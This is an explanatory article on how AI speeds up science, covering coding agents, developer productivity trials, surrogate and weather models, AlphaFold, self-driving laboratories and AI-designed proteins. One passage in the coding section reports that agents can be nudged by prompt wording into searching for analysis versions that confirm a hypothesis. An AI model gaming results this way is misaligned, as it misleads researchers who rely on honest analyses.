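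Scientists often adapt old software. OpenAI's *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* describes scientists using agents to modernise research software, much of which small academic teams originally wrote to accompany papers.

### Code that runs and is still wrong

Data analysis accounts for a third of the research sessions in Anthropic's study of Claude, and much of it suits iterative development. Rainey (2026) writes in *On AI for Quantitative Social Science* that the code for a political science project usually fits in six scripts or fewer and totals 500 to 2,500 lines. An agent can read all of this code and rerun it many times.

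The loop works best when there is an earlier result to compare with. In *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026) gave a language model the published data and code of 4,452 economics articles. For 496 of them, the model sped up a calculation more than tenfold, with similar or greater accuracy.

If an agent's code crashes, the agent gets an error message and can try again, but nothing alerts it if the code runs and returns a wrong number, because a new analysis has no known answer to check against. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) found that using an agent instead of a chatbot removed almost all failures in which the script didn't run or left out results, but only about half of those in which it ran and returned a wrong value.

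Agents can also optimise the wrong score. Alizadeh et al. found that subtle wording in a prompt could push them to search for a version of an analysis that confirms a hypothesis. If there is no real effect and an agent tries 20 independent versions, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%. People have always been able to search this way, but it took them longer.

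AI may take over some of the checking too. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well language models find errors in papers that evaluate government policies. The best models went from catching about 30% of the errors to catching 99% in the eighteen months to July 2026. The 99% comes from tests with a single error to find and doesn't count false alarms. Still, if models do this well on ordinary papers, code that runs but produces wrong numbers will become a much smaller problem.

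### METR's trials with programmers

Individual successes don't show how much faster AI makes people work on average. To measure that, researchers need to assign access to AI at random, as METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has done with programmers.

In the first trial, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in mature projects that they had known for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when AI was allowed. This is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much time AI saves them.

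METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, including ten from the first. METR (2026) gives these results:

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 of the same developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most. Lower pay ($50 an hour instead of $150) probably made this worse. Developers who worked on something else while an agent was running also found it hard to report how long a task took.

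*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that the developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. That fits METR's explanation, though the reanalysis couldn't cover tasks the developers never submitted. Both trials also predate the agents that set the factoring records, so they are a poor guide to what programmers can do with AI now.

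### A trial with social scientists

A more recent trial, reported in Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026), looked at whole research projects. In March 2026, Thomas Lyttelton, Maxim Massenkoff and Nathan Wilmers recruited quantitative social scientists at US and Canadian universities. They gave 400 researchers who didn't yet use coding agents free access to Claude Code for two months, and compared them with a control group over six months.

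송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 받은 연구자, 프로젝트는 14% 늘었지만 논문 성과는 뚜렷한 차이 없었다*, a Korean press report, describes the study's design in more detail. The control group had 560 people. The team assigned whole departments at random and registered its outcome measures in advance. MIT Sloan paid for the study and Anthropic supplied the accounts. Massenkoff works for Anthropic, and Wilmers took a paid position there during the study.

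The researchers with access started 14% more empirical projects than the control group. They reported these counts themselves, though, and someone who has just received a free tool might be quicker to call an idea a project. Their output of papers (including working papers and journal submissions and resubmissions) was 3.5% higher (95% confidence interval: −6.4% to +14.5%). Claude Opus 5.5 graded the papers and found practically no difference in quality.

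The trial doesn't quite establish that AI helps people start research but not finish it, because the interval for papers is wide enough to include a 14% increase. If the gap is real, there are several possible explanations.

A social science project that began in March may not be ready to submit by September, which explains why the additional projects hadn't yet become papers. It doesn't explain as well why people didn't finish their older projects sooner. Some of those must have been at the analysis stage in March, and authors can post a working paper without waiting for a journal.

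Limited take-up made the effects smaller. At six months, 46% of the researchers given access used coding agents regularly, compared with 27% of the control group. The average effect therefore reflects only about 19 additional regular users per 100 researchers, and the effect on each of them could be several times larger. But low take-up should dilute the effect on projects as much as the effect on papers, so it can't explain the difference between them. The short period of free access may explain a little of it. Only 31% of the researchers given access later paid for a subscription, so many may no longer have had the agent when their new projects reached the later stages.

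The remaining explanation is that coding wasn't what held the researchers back. The treated group increased its use of AI mainly for cleaning data, running analyses and checking whether results hold up under different assumptions. Among researchers who didn't use coding agents, 56% named getting data as a moderate or major constraint and 49% named writing, but 34% named cleaning data and coding. 雷峰网's *Anthropic 最新研究*, a Chinese press account, reports that 55% of the treated group found their work faster or coding easier, while 6% gained time to think or write.

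Data analysis takes 27.6% of research time across all fields, so by Amdahl's law, an agent that made it twice as fast would raise output by 16%. If only the additional 19 in every hundred gained this much, the average would rise by about 3%, which is close to the measured 3.5% and far too little for a trial of this size to detect. Quantitative social scientists may well spend a larger share of their time on data analysis, but the order of magnitude of this estimate is probably right.

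Another result supports this explanation. Among researchers who had spent more time coding than writing before the trial, access raised paper output by 23.6%. The team hadn't planned this comparison, so the result needs confirmation. The 248 researchers who already used agents when the trial began had 27% more papers than the control group and used AI in more stages of their work. But they chose the tools themselves and may have been more productive anyway.

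Software companies seem to have a similar problem. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) summarises Fiona Chen and James Stratton's study of 718 firms. After adopting agents, the firms wrote about 30% more code but didn't complete significantly more tasks, and reviewers asked for almost twice as many changes to each submission. The study is observational, so something else may have changed at the same time.

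A longer follow-up of the social scientists could settle the question. If publication lag is the main reason, the additional projects should lead to more papers during 2027. If obtaining data and writing papers are the bottlenecks, many of those projects will stay unfinished or take time away from others.

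## Modelling and simulation

An automated search is slow if each test takes ten hours of computing, no matter how quickly AI proposes changes. A surrogate model shortens the test by learning to imitate a slow simulation or measurement, then estimating the results for new cases in a fraction of the time.

Suppose a battery group wants to know how fast ions move through each of several thousand crystals, and one simulation takes ten hours. The group could make a surrogate like this:

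1. Pick 1,000 varied crystals and run the full simulation on each.
2. Train a model on 900 of them, with the crystal as the input and the simulated speed as the target output.
3. Compare the model's predictions for the other 100 with the simulated speeds.
4. If the errors are small enough, use the model for all further crystals.

A surrogate trained on simulations inherits their mistakes. In the search for a battery material, the simulated conductivity was at least fifty times too high, and a surrogate that matched the simulation perfectly would have given the same wrong number. Training on measurements avoids this, but measurements usually cost more.

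### When a surrogate pays for itself

Let N be the number of training runs, C the cost of each, T the cost of training the model and c the cost of one prediction. Answering Q questions costs QC by simulation and NC + T + Qc with the surrogate, so the surrogate is cheaper once

Q > (NC + T) / (C − c)

If training takes 500 hours of computing and a prediction takes a minute, the battery group breaks even at 1,052 crystals. If a prediction took an hour instead, the group would break even only slightly later, at 1,167. The break-even point depends mostly on how many simulations are needed to train the model.

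The overall gain also depends on how much the group uses the model. A one-minute prediction is 600 times faster than a ten-hour simulation. But for 10,000 crystals, the total computing time falls only by a factor of 9.4, because most of the remaining time goes to the training runs. For a million crystals, it falls by a factor of 368. If the group doesn't quite trust the model and still simulates every tenth crystal, the gain stays below 10 however many crystals it studies.

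Groups can avoid most of the initial work by sharing training data. Stanford HAI lists OMol25, a public dataset released in 2025 with more than 100 million quantum-mechanical calculations on molecules. A chemist who can start from these calculations may need few or no new simulations.

### AI compared with simulation and statistics

*The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (Manso, Fu and Thompson, 2026) examines how well AI does against older methods. It collects 2,507 comparisons of two methods on the same task, taken from 268 papers published between 2000 and early 2025 in 27 disciplines. In 1,122 of these, a neural network replaced either scientific computing (mostly physics-based simulation) or traditional statistics, which here includes simpler kinds of machine learning.

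| AI replaces | Better and cheaper | Better but costlier | Worse but cheaper | Worse and costlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific computing (297 cases) | 41.1% | 6.7% | 44.8% | 7.4% |
| Traditional statistics (825 cases) | 13.9% | 59.6% | 2.8% | 23.6% |

In the papers that gave numbers, AI used on average about 600 times less computing than scientific computing methods and ten times more than statistical methods. So AI mainly saves computing where the alternative is a simulation. Compared with statistics, it usually improves accuracy but uses more computing, and in almost a quarter of cases the extra computing brings no benefit.

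Half the time, replacing a simulation meant accepting less accurate results. In one case, a neural network estimated the properties of gravitational-wave sources about 10,000 times faster than the standard method, but the average error rose from 18% to 22%. An observatory that has to alert other telescopes within seconds might well accept the larger error. The trade-off has become less common. AI produced better results with less computation than scientific computing in 22% of the comparisons from before 2012, and in 49.5% of those from 2020 to 2024.

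Published comparisons probably make AI look somewhat better than it is. The people who write them have often developed the new method and may tune it more carefully than the old one. Fewer than half of the comparisons quantify the computation required, and some of those figures, including the factor of 10,000, cover only the time to make a prediction and exclude the N training runs.

The results differ widely between fields. AI performed better and used fewer resources in 38% of comparisons in Earth and space science, 22% in the physical sciences and 8% in the life sciences. The life sciences figure is low partly because AI there mostly replaces statistical methods, which already use few resources. But studies in Earth and space science and in the physical sciences compare AI with almost the same mix of older methods, so the gap between those two fields must come from the problems or the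 data. In engineering, AI performed worse and used more resources in 39% of comparisons.

Researchers can also use AI for only one part of a simulation. Manso and colleagues found 79 comparisons involving this approach, and in 70% of them it gave better results with less computation. The sample is small, but it suggests that replacing only the slowest part of a simulation is often better than replacing all of it.

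### Weather forecasting

Weather forecasting shows why AI does well in Earth science. A traditional model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure in each. It uses the laws of physics to calculate how these values change over the next several minutes, then repeats the calculation from the new values. A ten-day forecast takes more than a thousand of these steps.

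The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs one of the leading models of this type, the IFS, which has a grid spacing of 9 km (GeoGarage, 2025). ECMWF's learned model, the AIFS, contains no equations of motion. It takes in the state of the atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and uses that prediction as its next input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. Its grid is coarser, at about 30 km.

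To train the version of the AIFS that produces many forecasts at once, ECMWF used a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022, and then tuned the model on more recent operational data. ECMWF already had the reconstruction, so, like the battery group with its shared calculations, it didn't have to produce new data for this training.

ECMWF put its AI weather model, the AIFS, into daily operation in February 2025 and added an ensemble version, which produces multiple forecasts, that July. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026), AIFS forecasts several days ahead have errors 5 to 15% lower than those of the physics-based model for most variables. The ensemble improved some forecasts by up to 25%, though ECMWF found it worse at predicting temperatures high in the atmosphere. Version two, which went live in spring 2026, also forecasts ocean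 waves. In December 2026, ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) introduced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead.

Learned models are also fast. Stanford HAI reports that one of them, FourCastNet 3, produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes, 8 to 60 times faster than earlier approaches. At that speed, a researcher can run at least 360 such forecasts a day on the same hardware and study how small changes in today's weather alter the weather weeks later.

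However, the AIFS replaces only part of the forecasting process. Every forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's current state, which ECMWF makes by combining observations from satellites, aircraft and weather stations with a short earlier forecast (*From observations to forecasts*, 2026). The centre is now testing a model that skips this stage and predicts directly from observations. For now, it plans to combine learned and physics-based models rather than rely on learned models alone (ECMWF, 2026).

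Lower average errors don't show how well a model handles extremes, because violent storms contribute very little to the average. A model is likely to struggle with extremes partly because extremes are rare. A storm that hits a given place once a century had only about a 36% chance of hitting it between 1979 and 2022, so the model has to learn about such storms mainly from other places. Training a model to minimise squared error can also cause problems. If a storm will drop 100 mm of rain on one of two towns, with equal probability, the model will predict 50 mm for both, even though one will get 100 mm and the other none.

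An ensemble can avoid this problem. ECMWF trains its learned ensemble with a score that rewards a realistic spread, so half the forecasts can put the full 100 mm on one town and half on the other. ECMWF's *Bringing the surface ocean into the AIFS* (2026) compares a prototype's forecasts of two hurricanes, Idalia and Franklin, with those of the physics-based model, but two storms are too few to tell which approach is better at extremes.

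### AlphaFold

AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein, so it replaces a measurement rather than a simulation. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Reading the sequence of amino acids from DNA is cheap, but finding the shape by experiment takes months to years and can cost $100,000 or more (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*).

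AlphaFold2, which Google DeepMind presented in 2020, takes a protein's sequence and predicts the position of each amino acid in the folded chain, with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each. Its most important other input, according to *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026), is a set of related sequences from other species. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes along with a compensating mutation in the other, so pairs that change together across many species are probably close together in space. AlphaFold2 can also use the known structure of a similar protein, but it does almost as well without one.

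AlphaFold 2 learned the link between a protein's sequence and its shape from about 170,000 experimental structures, and then from its own most confident predictions. At $100,000 each, those structures would cost $17 billion to produce, which no company would have spent on training data. Biologists had been depositing them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since the 1970s, and since the 1990s they have had to do so to publish.

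The field also had a reliable test. Since 1994, organisers of a regular competition have asked teams to predict protein structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. Until 2016, the winners' average scores rarely exceeded 40 out of 100. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018 and AlphaFold2 nearly 90 in 2020, about the level the organisers considered equal to an experimental result. By July 2022, a free database held predictions for over 200 million proteins.

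AlphaFold2 typically predicts one static shape for a protein, while many proteins change shape as they work. It doesn't show what happens when a drug, a metal ion or another protein binds to them, though AlphaFold3, released in 2024, does predict such complexes. Some parts of proteins have no fixed shape to predict. Hill and Stein also cite a comparison with about 100 experimental structures, which found that roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold2 placed with the highest confidence were meaningfully out of place.

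### What AlphaFold did to research

For most proteins, AlphaFold turned a year or more of work into a download. How much more research has that produced?

Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), of the Innovation Growth Lab, compared researchers whose work builds on AlphaFold2 with other structural biologists, using data on 5 million papers, patents and protein structures. The AlphaFold2 group published 2.5% more papers and submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures. Researchers who adopted other recent advances in the field had a similar rise in papers. The study measures adoption by citations, which only loosely reflect use, and it can't rule out that productive researchers were quicker to adopt AlphaFold2.

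Hill and Stein looked at the whole field and found that the number of experimental structures deposited each year had hardly changed since the predictions came out. That doesn't necessarily contradict the 45 to 49% increase among adopters. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) reports that papers citing AlphaFold2 accounted for 20.5% of new structures in 2024. If AlphaFold2 had caused the entire increase in that group, the field's total would be only about 7% higher than without it, which would be easy to miss.

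Biologists still determine protein structures by experiment, even though they can download predicted ones, partly because the predictions make the experiments easier. X-ray crystallography, the most common technique, records only part of the information needed to reconstruct a protein's structure. Researchers usually fill the gap by starting from the known structure of a similar protein, but for unfamiliar proteins there was often none. By early 2024, when researchers solved unfamiliar proteins from a starting structure, they used an AlphaFold prediction more than half the time.

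To measure AlphaFold's effect on other biology, Hill and Stein compared proteins whose structures were still unknown with those whose structures were already known, about which AlphaFold gave little new information. They followed 546,646 proteins, about 8% of which had an experimental structure before July 2021, and excluded papers that only reported structures. After the release, the number of papers on previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to papers on solved ones. By 2024 this relative increase had reached 35 to 40%.

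One of these papers came from a group studying how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. The group knew that a protein on the egg was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's structure of a little-known protein, Tmem81, led them to suspect that Tmem81 formed a complex with two other sperm proteins, and they then confirmed this in the laboratory.

The 16 to 25% increase in papers on unsolved proteins, relative to solved ones, could reflect more research overall or only a shift between proteins. Before AlphaFold, an average solved protein had 9 to 18 times as many papers as an average unsolved one, so unsolved proteins accounted for roughly 40 to 55% of all papers. If work on solved proteins continued as before, total output rose by about 6 to 14%. If researchers moved from solved proteins to unsolved ones, total output may not have risen at all.

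Hill and Stein found no matching rise in the next stage, in which researchers test whether potential drugs bind to a protein. The estimate is imprecise, its data end in 2024, and drug companies leave many of their tests unpublished. A likely explanation is that a structure isn't much use to a drug developer until somebody knows what the protein does in a disease.

Researchers disagree about whether AlphaFold has led structural biologists to explore unfamiliar proteins and structures. Mohnen and Gans compared proteins according to how much of their structure AlphaFold2 predicts with confidence. For proteins whose entire structure it predicts with confidence, deposits of experimental structures rose by 41%, driven by a 64% increase in further work on proteins that already had a structure. First structures of unsolved proteins didn't increase, and those that were produced more often resembled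 known structures. Structures with new types of fold became rarer.

Sun and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The share of novel proteins in new projects had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year, but it stopped falling after AlphaFold2 came out. By late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. This is the weaker of the two designs because the decline might have levelled off anyway. But the change was concentrated in papers that cite AlphaFold and in proteins with confident predictions, as we would expect if AlphaFold caused it. Mohnen and Gans also sorted proteins by prediction confidence, so the two results are hard to reconcile.

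*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) tracked concepts in structural biology papers and found that AlphaFold revived many dormant questions but produced few new concepts outside a small group of computational researchers. Cryo-electron microscopy, which images frozen proteins, had a broader effect because it changed how experimenters worked across the field.

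### Where learned models break down

A surrogate is least reliable on cases that differ from its training data. If the battery group trained its model on crystals at room temperature, the training data would not cover a crystal that changes its structure at 200 °C. ECMWF had a milder version of this problem when it upgraded the physics-based system that supplies the AIFS's starting conditions. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports that forecasts got worse, especially in the Arctic, because the new inputs differed from the AIFS's training data. Further training on data from the upgraded system helped.

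Adding physical knowledge to a purely statistical model can prevent errors such as predicting a negative amount of rain. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes building limits on such values into the model and reports substantially better rain forecasts.

AlphaFold2 is less confident about proteins that have few known relatives, because it has few mutations to compare. New experiments on those proteins would help the next generation of models most. Yet if Mohnen and Gans are right, AlphaFold2 draws laboratories towards proteins similar to those already solved, so the archive of structures grows but gains few unfamiliar kinds of protein. A laboratory that solves a protein with few known relatives bears the full cost, while most of the benefit goes to whoever trains the next model. Funders could correct this by paying extra for such structures.

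A model can predict well without explaining what it predicts. AlphaFold2 gives a protein's final shape but not how the chain folds into it. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson note a concern that scientists who rely on such tools will become worse at understanding mechanisms. In many projects the missing explanation doesn't matter, because a biologist can use a correct shape to plan an experiment without knowing why it is correct.

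An explanation matters more when conditions change. The equations in a physics-based weather model should still hold in a much warmer climate, although some of its approximations may not. A model trained on the weather of 1979 to 2022 relies on patterns that may not hold in that climate. Researchers can partly test this by leaving the warmest years out of the training data and checking how well the model predicts them.

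## Prototyping and laboratory experiments

When a model predicts something about an unfamiliar material, someone still has to make the material and measure it. Engineers describe this work as a cycle of four steps. For a group that wants a longer-lasting battery electrolyte, they are:

1. Design: choose a recipe.
2. Build: mix the ingredients and assemble a test cell.
3. Test: charge and discharge the cell until it wears out.
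4. Learn: work out what the result implies for the next recipe.

AI mainly shortens the time spent designing prototypes and learning from test results. Robots can shorten the time spent building prototypes and handling them during tests. Neither makes a battery cell wear out faster, but a model can sometimes predict a cell's life from its first few dozen charge cycles.

Experiments can take a long time to produce an answer because the data must wait for an expert to analyse them. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes giving Claude the raw files from two instruments that chemists use to check what a compound is and how pure it is. Claude returned its results in 23 and 19 minutes, and its purity figure of 96.4% agreed with the laboratory's 96.33%. A chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour, so Claude sped up the analysis itself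 only modestly. But the laboratory's report arrived four days after the first measurement, a normal delay when chemists analyse one molecule at a time and have other work to do.

Laboratories can also speed up the whole cycle by choosing experiments better, so that they need fewer, or by running more of them per day, which usually requires robots. A self-driving laboratory does both, with software choosing each experiment and robots carrying it out.

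### Choosing the next experiment

A group usually chooses the next recipe to test by Bayesian optimisation. It fits a statistical model to its results so far. For each untested recipe, the model predicts a result μ with a standard deviation σ, which is larger for recipes less like those already tested. A rule combines μ and σ into a score, and the group tests the recipe with the highest score.

One common rule is expected improvement: the average amount by which a recipe would beat the best result so far, b, counting anything worse than b as zero. If the model's errors follow a bell curve, this is

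EI = (μ − b)Φ(z) + σφ(z), where z = (μ − b)/σ

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ is the area under it to the left of z.

Suppose the best cell so far lasted 100 cycles. Recipe A is a small variation on that cell's recipe, while recipe B uses an unfamiliar solvent.

| | Prediction (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Chance of beating 100 cycles | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
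| Recipe A | 105 cycles | 5 | 84% | 5.4 cycles |
| Recipe B | 90 cycles | 40 | 40% | 11.5 cycles |

The group should test B, even though it will probably do worse than the current best, because it might do much better. If σ for B were 20 instead of 40, its expected improvement would be only 4.0, and the group should test A. The choice depends on how accurately the model estimates uncertainty. If the model underestimates it, the group will keep testing recipes close to those it already knows.

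### How many experiments good choices save

*Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed measurements of this gain. The acceleration factor is the number of experiments a reference method needs to reach a target, divided by the number the guided search needs. Reported values ranged from 1.3 to 100, with a median of 6. Only 40% of the 111 studies examined made this comparison, and groups with disappointing results may be less likely to publish them.

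Guided searches were usually compared with random choice, which is slow. A random search needs 69 experiments for a 50% chance of finding a recipe in the top 1%. At the median speedup, a guided search would need about 12.

Chemists don't choose experiments at random, so comparing optimisers with people matters more than comparing them with random choice, but few studies make that comparison. In one, 50 expert chemists and an optimiser each tried to raise the yield of the same reaction. Over the first five experiments, the chemists' yields were 15% higher. By the fifteenth, the optimiser had overtaken them on average, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists found. In a much simpler problem, where the only choice was a single temperature, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the optimiser needed 10. But people aren't always a strong baseline. In a search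 for battery electrolytes, random choice reached the target 1.3 times as fast as a person did.

The factor tends to be larger when there are more variables to adjust, which is also where intuition helps least. It also depends on the target. In one search for tough mechanical structures, the factor was 18 or 56, depending on how tough the structure had to be. Adesiji and colleagues found that the guided search's lead over random choice typically peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per variable. A laboratory that is going to test nearly every option gains little from choosing the order.

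### More experiments per day

A robot can do more experiments in a day than a person by working longer hours. *Infrastructure First* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm that tests water quality at about human speed but completes 40 to 45 tests a day, compared with 12 to 15 for a skilled operator. At 25 to 30 minutes per test, the robot must be working for most of the day and night, which explains the entire gain.

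*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and Gusev, 2020) describes an early example of both gains together. The group automated the researcher instead of each machine, using a robot that moved freely around a laboratory and operated its instruments. The robot searched for mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water. Guided by Bayesian optimisation over ten variables, it ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. This sixfold improvement doesn't measure how much sooner the robot found the mixtures than a chemist would have.

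When results arrive immediately, the gains from choosing experiments better and running them faster multiply. Suppose a random search for an electrolyte needs 240 cells and a technician makes four a day, so the search takes 60 days. Choosing well enough to need only a sixth as many cells reduces this to 10 days, and a robot that makes cells three times as fast reduces it to 20. Together they reduce it to just over 3 days.

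Now suppose each cell has to run for 30 days before it gives a result. The guided search needs only 40 cells, but each round has to finish before the next can be chosen, so four rounds of ten cells take at least 120 days. With a test channel for every cell, the robot could instead make all 240 random cells in 20 days and have the last result on day 50. The guided search would then use one-sixth of the materials but take more than twice as long. With only 32 test channels, the number Hong, Wang and colleagues had for their electrolytes, the random search would need eight rounds, or 240 days, and the guided search would again be faster.

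### The A-Lab dispute

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes inorganic powders. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) gave it 58 target materials that calculations predicted to be stable or nearly so. For each target, models trained on published recipes proposed up to five recipes, each with a heating temperature. Robots then mixed the powders, heated them, ground the product and measured how it scattered X-rays. Software compared the scattering pattern with the one expected from the target. If less than half of the product was the target, another algorithm used results from the failed reactions to choose new ingredients.

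In 17 days, A-Lab tried 355 recipes, about 21 a day, and the team reported 41 new materials. Only 37% of the recipes worked, so it helped to be able to try many. Recipes modelled on the literature produced 35 of the 41, and the learning algorithm found recipes for the other six.

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, checked the reported materials one by one and concluded that none of them was new. They attributed the mistaken claims mainly to unreliable automated X-ray analysis and to predictions that ignored disorder. The predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, but in real crystals two similar metals often share the same positions at random, and X-rays can't always distinguish the two arrangements. Leeman and colleagues estimated that two-thirds of the claimed successes were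 probably known disordered materials. They argued that anyone claiming a new material should also test whether known compounds can explain the X-ray pattern.

Gerbrand Ceder, who heads the Berkeley group, first replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can do. He accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*. In a formal correction in 2026, *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained that "new" meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one material that had been in the training data by mistake and analysed the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and finding the evidence for four inconclusive. The original paper's title now refers to "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

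The corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%. That is still good for robots making powders they have no recipe for, but it measures successful synthesis rather than discovery. Chemists took more than two years to agree on much of what the robots had made in 17 days. A laboratory that produced ten times as many powders would need far better analysis before anyone could trust a count of its discoveries.

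The same problem has recurred with newer design tools. Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystal structures that should have desired properties, and its developers demonstrated it with a compound of tantalum, chromium and oxygen. Juelsholt (2025) points out in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions* that the two metals were disordered when chemists made the compound.

Identifying a material also doesn't show that it is useful. Some automated searches avoid both problems by measuring the desired property directly. Adesiji and colleagues review one in which a platform made and tested mixtures of copper, antimony and sulphur as catalysts for producing hydrogen. The best mixture found by Bayesian optimisation was 2.3 times as active as the mixtures from random sampling, which is an improvement even if the catalyst isn't new to science.

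### Language models in the laboratory

Unlike a Bayesian optimiser, which can adjust only the variables people give it, a language model can also read papers and suggest new ingredients. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) announced a large test of this idea with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks.

Cell-free protein synthesis makes proteins with the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells. It needs many ingredients, and the best proportions are hard to predict. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 designed plates of 78 mixtures, with four copies of each. Software rejected designs that the laboratory couldn't carry out. Ginkgo's robots then ran the reactions and returned the results to GPT-5, which interpreted them and designed the next round.

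The laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures over six rounds in six months. The best one made a standard fluorescent protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the best published recipe ($698), and yielded 27% more protein per litre. Only two of the 480 plates had basic design flaws.

Much of the 40% saving apparently didn't come from GPT-5's choices. The two most expensive ingredients, the bacterial extract and the DNA, make up more than 90% of the published recipe's cost. Ginkgo's standard reaction already used less of both, and the protocol fixed the amounts, so GPT-5 apparently didn't choose them. The cost per litre fell by about $390, and the figures in the paper imply that savings on all the other ingredients account for only about $65 of this.

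The rest of the 40% came from the higher yield. GPT-5's recipes helped raise it, but Ginkgo's staff also changed the DNA design and improved the extract halfway through the experiment. At the same point, GPT-5 got access to the internet and to the paper describing the published recipe. The experiment shows that a language model can direct a laboratory, but not that it does so better or faster than a Bayesian optimiser or a team of biochemists, because nobody gave either of them the same number of plates.

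A reaction usually takes 20 hours, but a round of the project took a month on average, partly because people still prepared and loaded the ingredients, tested some of them by hand and wrote the robots' protocols. One of the best mixtures also did less well with other proteins. Only six of the twelve that Smith and colleagues tried reached amounts visible in a standard test, so other proteins may need their own searches.

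Another obstacle is that laboratory instruments rarely work together. In August 2026, Anthropic opened early access to its Model Hardware Standard, a common format that lets an agent find a device, learn its limits and send it simple commands such as "get temperature". Anthropic reports that the standard cuts the time needed to connect instruments from weeks or months to hours or minutes.

Connecting instruments faster could matter more than faster robots, because it changes which experiments are worth automating. If connecting the instruments takes 320 hours and automation then saves 25 minutes of work per test, the laboratory has to run 768 tests to break even, and most research projects never repeat the same test that many times. If connecting them takes four hours, the laboratory breaks even after ten tests.

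In one early trial of Claude, a group at Carnegie Mellon University took about a third as long as before to measure how a substance's effect varies with its dose. In another trial, at the drug company Genentech, protein samples foamed and caused errors, and researchers had to explain to Claude that the cause was physical and not a software bug.

### Proteins designed by Claude

Protein design shows how much AI can improve the design step when there is a clear test of whether a design works. A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target protein, as many drugs do. Designing one from scratch has usually taken a specialist weeks or months.

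Anthropic asked two Claude models to design small binders for 15 targets. With almost no human guidance, Claude chose where on each target the binder should attach, ran existing specialised models to generate and screen candidates, and picked which designs to make. A session covering many targets lasted 48 hours. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, then made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 attached to their targets, including at least one design for 14 of the 15 targets.

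| | Designs that worked |
|---|---|
| Typical project today | 10–15% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, many targets at once | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, many targets at once | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target at a time | 35.1% |

The 10 to 15% figure comes from a public collection of other groups' designs, so the targets differ, and many of Claude's targets were well-studied benchmarks. A comparison on a single target, the protein RBX1, is more informative. There, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked, compared with 3.7% of the entries in a public competition, and its top-ranked design attached more tightly than the competition's winner. But none of 90 designs for another protein, which has a smooth surface with little to hold on to, was confirmed to work.

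A higher success rate saves money more than time. To get ten binders, a laboratory would have to make about 80 designs at a 12.5% success rate, but only about 29 at 35%. Both batches take about the same time because the laboratory can make and test the designs in parallel.

The time saving comes from the design work, while laboratory tests still take weeks. If design used to take four weeks and testing takes three, cutting design to two days brings the total from 49 days to 23, a speedup of 2.1. Instant design would raise the speedup only to 2.3. A binder is also only the start of a drug, which has to pass many other tests before clinical trials.

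### What resists automation

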